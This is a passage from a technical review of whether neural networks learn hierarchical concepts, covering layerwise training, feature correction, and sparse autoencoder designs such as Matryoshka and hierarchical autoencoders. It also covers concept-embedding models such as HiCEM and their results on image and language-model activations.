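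1. Cluster small patches of the current representation and use each cluster centre as a filter.
2. Train two further layers to predict the picture's label from the filters' output.
3. Discard the upper of these two layers and use the output of the lower one as the next representation.

Under their assumptions, the second step gives similar representations to patches from the same hidden category, even if the patches look different, so the next round of clustering can group them. Clustering also gives each group its own filter, and ordinary training has no explicit step that does this.

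On CIFAR-10, two rounds followed by a small classifier gave 73.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a similar network trained the usual way. When random projections replaced the training in the second step, accuracy fell to 58.6%, so the labels helped to form useful groups. These accuracies don't show whether any group matches a category that people would name.

### Higher layers correcting lower ones

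Training one layer at a time can also teach a layer the wrong features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate this with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, the lower part of the network would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would use this result to build the squared term. If the lower part trains alone, it also fits some of the squared term and may learn (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴ instead, which mixes some x₃ into the feature for x₁. When all the layers train together, the higher ones gradually account for the squared term, and x₃ disappears from the lower feature.

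Allen-Zhu and Li proved that certain deep networks with quadratic activation functions learn efficiently through such corrections. The proof requires each level of the target to matter much less than the level below it. CIFAR-10 seems to fit this pattern, since a network with two hidden layers can classify over 75% of the images, while an eighth layer adds less than one percentage point over seven. Ren and colleagues didn't need corrections for the Random Hierarchy Model, because the label and the finer details of a tuple are independent once the tuple is known, so the lower layers get a clean signal.

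Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the first layer of an AlexNet alone for 80 epochs, until its filters stopped improving. The filters improved again once the other layers began to train. Joint training may therefore remove unwanted components from a filter even when the only labels are for the network's output. However, Allen-Zhu and Li show only pictures of the filters and do not measure how well each one matches a concept.

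### Uneven and irregular hierarchies

The original model gives every expansion the same probability, but real parts have common and rare forms. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the k-th most common expansion at one level a probability proportional to 1/k¹⁺ᵃ. When the number of classes equals the number of symbols per level, v, the network needs about v · mᴸ⁻¹/f examples to learn an expansion of probability f.

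For v = m = 8 and a depth of 3, learning an expansion used half the time takes about 1,000 examples, and learning one used 1% of the time takes about 51,000. The error therefore falls gradually instead of all at once. If a = 1, the error eventually halves each time the training set quadruples. For networks that predict the next word, however, the long-run rate of improvement depends on the hierarchy rather than on these frequencies.

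In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) also varied the shape of the tree. Symbols could expand into two or three others, so a learner had to work out which neighbouring symbols belonged together, and some strings could be parsed in several ways. An algorithm based on correlations with the label still recovers the rules, except for the names of the hidden symbols, if the vocabulary is large enough.

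The data needs of convolutional networks and transformers grew as this algorithm predicts. A third network had separate filters for pairs and triples at each level, which built in the possible shapes of the tree. Its data needs grew at a similar rate, but with three levels it needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network fell in between. A prior for hierarchy can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, although this comparison doesn't test what single filters represent. The theory still requires every branch to have the same depth.

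*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) lets any symbol expand into any pair, with random, unequal probabilities. One parameter controls how many expansions per symbol are likely enough to matter, from one to all possible pairs.

### How closely photographs fit

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) lists the constraints of the original model: a fixed tree, no ambiguity, vocabularies of equal size, and the same number of equally likely expansions for every symbol. Most of these do not hold for photographs. A fish may face either way or be half hidden, so its parts have no fixed positions. A grey curve is ambiguous because it may belong to a fin, a wing or a boat.

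The model also expands each symbol independently of its neighbours, so it may put a trout's head on a shark's tail. It can avoid such mixtures by using separate symbols for each kind's parts, but those symbols may then have the same label statistics.

Cagnetta and colleagues nevertheless used their formula to estimate how many images a network needs to learn CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, a depth of 3 and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the depth and the number of synonyms are plausible guesses rather than measurements, and the range is wide enough to fit many other explanations.

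The assumption of local correlation is easier to check. In their work on logical gates, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network on a single random patch of 3 × 3 pixels from each ImageNet picture. The correct class was among its five best guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. So even nine pixels carry some information about the label, though much of it may just be colour. The theorems require such correlations at every level of the hierarchy, but this test didn't examine larger parts such as fins.

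## Finding a hierarchy of concepts in a trained network's activations

In the proof by Ren and colleagues, a network learns a hierarchy without having a unit for each hidden part. If networks trained on photographs do the same, inspecting their filters one at a time won't reveal the parts. An alternative is to train a second model on the network's activations and build the prior for hierarchy into that model. If the second model's units match sub-concepts, the network has learned those sub-concepts in a form that the second model can separate without labels. The network's own filters stay mixed, so this work bears more on whether sub-concepts can be found than on whether training can align filters with them.

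### More concepts than filters

Mixed filters may be due to superposition, which SoLU was meant to reduce. Suppose a layer has four filters and represents each concept by activating two of them. The six possible pairs can represent fins (filters 1 and 2), wheels (1 and 3), windows (1 and 4), fur (2 and 3), wings (2 and 4) and leaves (3 and 4). Filter 1 fires on fins, wheels and windows, and no filter represents a single concept. The next layer can still identify the concept if a picture contains only one. But fins and leaves together activate all four filters, as do wheels and wings, so the next layer can't distinguish these combinations. The scheme therefore works only if few of the concepts occur at once.

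*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes concepts under superposition as directions in activation space that overlap slightly. These overlaps can be much smaller in a larger layer. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer with 512 filters could therefore represent far more than 512 concepts, in which case no rotation of the layer could give each concept its own filter.

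### Learning a new set of units

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It usually has many more units than the layer it reads. From the layer's activations x it computes its own activations f, and from these it reconstructs x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The loss, which needs no labels, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each picture with only a few active units. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction, and these directions together form the dictionary.

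In the example with four filters, an autoencoder with six units could compute the activation for fins as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the other five activations in the same way. A picture with only fins gives x = (1, 1, 0, 0). The unit for fins then has an activation of 1 and the other five have 0, so the autoencoder has one unit per concept, although no filter in the layer matches a single concept.

In tests by Colin and colleagues, people found such directions clearer than single neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries help find more units with one clear meaning. But the basic autoencoder treats all its units alike, so its structure doesn't reflect relations such as every trout being a fish. This omission causes a specific error.

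### Broad units with holes

Suppose a layer represents "fish" and "trout" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a picture of a trout activates both. An autoencoder with one unit for each direction needs both units to reconstruct the picture, and their activations add up to 2. If the trout unit's direction is instead the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1, that unit can reconstruct the picture alone with an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the sparsity penalty favours the second solution, in which the fish unit fires on every fish except trout.

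Chanin and colleagues named this error feature absorption. They first produced it with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the unit for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using the first letters of words as broad concepts. In one autoencoder, unit 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although a linear classifier could read the word's first letter from the same activations. Unit 1085 fired instead, as it did on other spellings such as "SHORT". Unit 1085's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with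 S" direction as unit 6510's did, but unit 1085 fired about five times as strongly. Switching off unit 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other unit did. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from unit 1085, switching it off had little effect.

Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active units per word. A person who looked only at the words that activate unit 6510 most strongly would not notice that it fails to activate for some words when it should.

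A related change, feature splitting, replaces a broad unit with narrower ones. In one autoencoder, the letter L had one unit for capitals and another for lower case. If a dictionary had units for all five kinds of fish in CIFAR-100, each could absorb the "fish" direction, which could make a separate fish unit unnecessary. That would do little harm to the 2016 hypothesis at the lowest level, because trout would still have a unit and "fish" already has a label. But unlabelled concepts in the middle of a hierarchy, such as "flat-bodied fish", could lose their units in the same way.

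### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that absorption has a cost. They put the units in a fixed order and require the first m₁ units to reconstruct the activations without help, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors,

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

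where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m units, along with a standard auxiliary term. The nesting gives the design its name, after Russian dolls.

In one example, a dictionary's first unit is for fish and its second is for trout. If the fish unit fires on a trout picture, using that unit alone leaves a squared error of 1, from the missing trout direction. If the trout unit has absorbed "fish", the fish unit doesn't fire and the error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the picture perfectly in both cases, but absorption makes the sum of the errors higher. Early units also help most if they apply to many inputs, so broad concepts tend to come first.

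The researchers tested the design on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 units and five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048 units. The table compares it with an ordinary autoencoder when both average 40 active units. The absorption rate is the share of words for which a linear classifier recognises the first letter but a different unit activates in place of the letter's own.

| | Ordinary | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
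| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Units needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption thus fell by about 90%, though reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 units had a unit for female words that did not fire on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own unit. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 units had both a unit for "Lily" and a unit for female words that also fired on "Lily". However, a language model given written descriptions of the units predicted where they would fire about as well for the ordinary autoencoder as for the Matryoshka one, so the nesting mainly helped units for broad concepts fire on examples they would otherwise have missed.

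The order also doesn't form a tree, because nothing in the loss connects a narrow unit to a particular broad one. The designers choose how many units each level has. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the nesting doesn't guarantee that every training run will produce the same useful units.

### Children attached to parents

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the tree into the autoencoder. Each unit in a top-level dictionary has its own small autoencoder, with 16 or 64 child units. The reconstruction is

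x̂ = Σⱼ [zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ gⱼ(Vⱼx)],

where the sum runs over the active parents. Parent j contributes its direction dⱼ with activation zⱼ. The matrix Vⱼ reduces x to four or eight numbers, gⱼ is the small autoencoder, and Uⱼ converts its output back to the original size. A child can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have only one active child.

This follows a finding that language models represent "corgi" roughly as "dog" plus a correction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The parent supplies the shared part, so the child is less likely to absorb it. Another loss term trains the parents to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as in the Matryoshka design. The method needs little extra computation because it skips the children of inactive parents.

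Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. It had less absorption of first letters than an ordinary autoencoder, and absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. The sets of units it used for the same sentence in different languages also overlapped more. Of the eight strongest units for an English text and its French translation, about four differed, compared with about five for the ordinary autoencoder.

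The rule of one active child per parent resembles GSMax and suits children that are kinds of their parent. The architecture makes each child depend on its parent but doesn't require it to be a kind of that parent, and some of the children that the autoencoder learned are not. A parent for marriage had children for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area had a child for Stanford. An airport parent had one child for American airports and another for airport size, two properties that can apply to the same airport.

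### One concept at a time

Costa and colleagues changed how the autoencoder chooses its units. Their design uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Start with the full activation vector as the remainder.
2. Find the dictionary direction that best matches the remainder.
3. Subtract that direction's contribution.
4. Repeat with what is left.

If a trout picture has the activations 2 × fish + 1 × trout, the first step selects "fish" because its match is 2. Subtracting 2 × fish leaves the trout direction, which the second step selects. The method therefore looks for the narrow concept only after accounting for the broad one.

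A comparison of autoencoder designs used artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were top-level concepts, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed the parents into the children. The Matryoshka version kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings by making their directions point away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and the sibling relations when siblings were at most moderately similar, but became less accurate as their similarity grew. That limit matters for similar classes such as crabs and lobsters.

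On four pretrained vision models, matching pursuit reconstructed more of the activations than the other designs with the same number of active units. This comparison measures how compactly the units describe a layer, but not whether people would recognise them. Costa and colleagues caution that the method may work poorly for categorical concepts, which would include the kinds within a super-class.

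### Checking the hierarchy

A hierarchy of units also needs a test of which pairs are parent and child. One condition is coverage, meaning that the parent is active whenever the child is. Coverage alone is not enough, because a unit for blue water might pass as the parent of trout if every trout in the data were underwater. *Tree SAE* (2026) therefore also requires both units to help reconstruct the child concept. It takes the dot product of each unit's direction with the child concept's true direction, and the smaller of the two is the pair's score. In the earlier example, the units for fish and trout both have a dot product of 0.71 with the combined direction of a trout picture, so the pair scores 0.71. A water unit at right angles to both would score zero when paired with the trout unit.

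*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to computing the sparsity penalty separately for each input. The description of a trout picture with the lowest penalty leaves out the fish unit, even though that unit is active for other fish pictures. Adding a penalty for this inconsistency between inputs reduced both problems without making the reconstruction worse.

Most of these measurements come from language models. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested current designs trained on visual data against a common set of requirements. The units generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption still damaged them systematically, in both its original form and a softer, graded one. The low absorption rate for first letters in Gemma therefore doesn't mean that absorption is solved for images.

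### Sub-concepts beneath labelled concepts

Autoencoders can also start from concepts that people have already labelled. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* starts with a concept embedding model, a variant of the concept bottleneck that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single unit. The vector for "contains vegetables" can then also carry information about which vegetables are present. Concept splitting extracts it as follows:

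1. Train the model on the coarse concept labels and the task's own labels, and record the vector for each concept in each training picture.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors from pictures in which the model detects the concept, and another on the vectors from the remaining pictures.
3. Treat each autoencoder unit as a candidate sub-concept, and label the pictures that activate it.
4. Train a new network, called a hierarchical concept embedding model or HiCEM, on the coarse labels and the new ones.

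To give the candidates human meanings, the researchers compared them with a bank of annotated concepts that they had withheld from the first model. They matched each concept in the bank to the candidate with the highest ROC-AUC, if it exceeded 0.7. They dropped the other candidates before step 4, so the new network learned only candidates that matched a concept in the bank. The table shows the average ROC-AUC of the matched sub-concepts on test images. The control has the same architecture and coarse labels but no labels for sub-concepts.

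| Dataset | Labelled concept | Sub-concept | Control | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits | First digit above 3 | First digit is 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Coloured shapes | Polygon | Square | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CUB birds | Light-coloured body part | Its exact colour | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Animals | Patterned | Spots | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Synthetic kitchens | Contains fruit | Contains apples | 0.75 | 0.88 |

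The variant that sorts vectors into exclusive clusters scored 0.90 on the birds, perhaps because a body part's colours mostly exclude each other, though the variant also used a different matching rule. Splitting recovered the sub-concepts almost perfectly when the vectors were replaced with ones that encoded them perfectly, so the main limit is what the vectors contain.

ImageNet has no bank of withheld concepts, so 20 people judged the results there. They accepted a sub-concept's name as an example of its parent, or as the same thing, in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that a picture showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random pictures. But the first model was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes as well as 55 broad concepts, so some of the sub-concepts may have been among those narrow classes.

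Deep-HiCEM, which Hill and colleagues introduced in March 2026, replaces the autoencoder with a two-level one modelled on Muchane and colleagues' design. The new autoencoder has 4,096 parent units, each with 512 children, and allows 16 active children per parent instead of one, which helps when a kitchen contains both red and green apples. On the four datasets shared with HiCEM, Deep-HiCEM's scores for sub-concepts were within three points of HiCEM's. In the kitchens made for the deeper test, most of the annotated varieties, such as red apples, had a match.

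The recipes in that test depended on the varieties. Apple crumble always used the same one of five kinds of apple, so training on the task labels encouraged the network to distinguish them. Hill and colleagues built their models on the frozen features of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Captions often name things like apples and onions, so the features may have contained the sub-concepts before any training on the coarse labels. Correcting a discovered concept by hand sometimes made the network's answers worse, which Hill and colleagues attribute to errors or biases in the discovered labels.

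### Concepts that a language model names

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hierarchy of concepts without human annotation, but the network doesn't discover it. GPT-4, a language model, listed features for recognising each broad class, such as "dog". For the narrow classes, the researchers reused an earlier bottleneck model's lists, which a language model had also written. Each phrase in these lists has its own unit, which is trained so that its activations across pictures resemble CLIP's scores for how well the phrase fits each picture.

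The class levels also come from outside the network. GPT-4 grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 broader classes and the 200 bird species into 70. For CIFAR-100, the researchers used the dataset's own 20 super-classes, training one classifier on those and another on all 100 fine labels. "Label-free" therefore refers only to the concepts, since the network received the labels that Li and colleagues had withheld in 2016.

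With a convolutional network as its base, the model's accuracy on the fine classes of CIFAR-100 was 69.5%, compared with 65.1% for an earlier label-free bottleneck with one level. The extra concepts alone don't seem to explain such gains. On ImageNet, giving the one-level model as many concepts as the two-level one raised its accuracy only from 71.95% to 72.09%, while the two-level model reached 75.5%. Fifty people rated how well the explanations helped them understand a classification, and the average was 3.39 out of 5 with two levels and 2.85 with one. These experiments support using a hierarchy in explanations, but they didn't test whether a network can form one from top-level labels.

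### From found concepts to trained units

An autoencoder unit that responds to trout shows that a layer encodes trout along some direction, and it is stronger evidence of this than a classifier trained on trout labels. But that direction may span hundreds of filters. HiCEM also assigns the discovered sub-concepts to units inside a network, using machine-generated labels and a selection step that depends on human annotations.

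The control in the HiCEM experiments is closer to the original question. Its sub-concept units had no labels, and the network computed the probability of a labelled concept mainly from the largest probabilities among the units below it. The 2016 control used nearly the same rule and did no better than random units on CIFAR-100. The HiCEM control did better than guessing, scoring from 0.73 to 0.88.

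Much of that may come from the task labels. In the dataset of coloured shapes, each of the 48 classes is a combination of shape, colour and background, so the label determines every sub-concept. A bird's species also largely determines its colours. The kitchens are a harder test, because the label "fruit salad" doesn't specify which fruits are on the counter. The control scored 0.75 there, which is only slightly above the lowest average we could expect if the 0.7 cutoff also applied to its matches.
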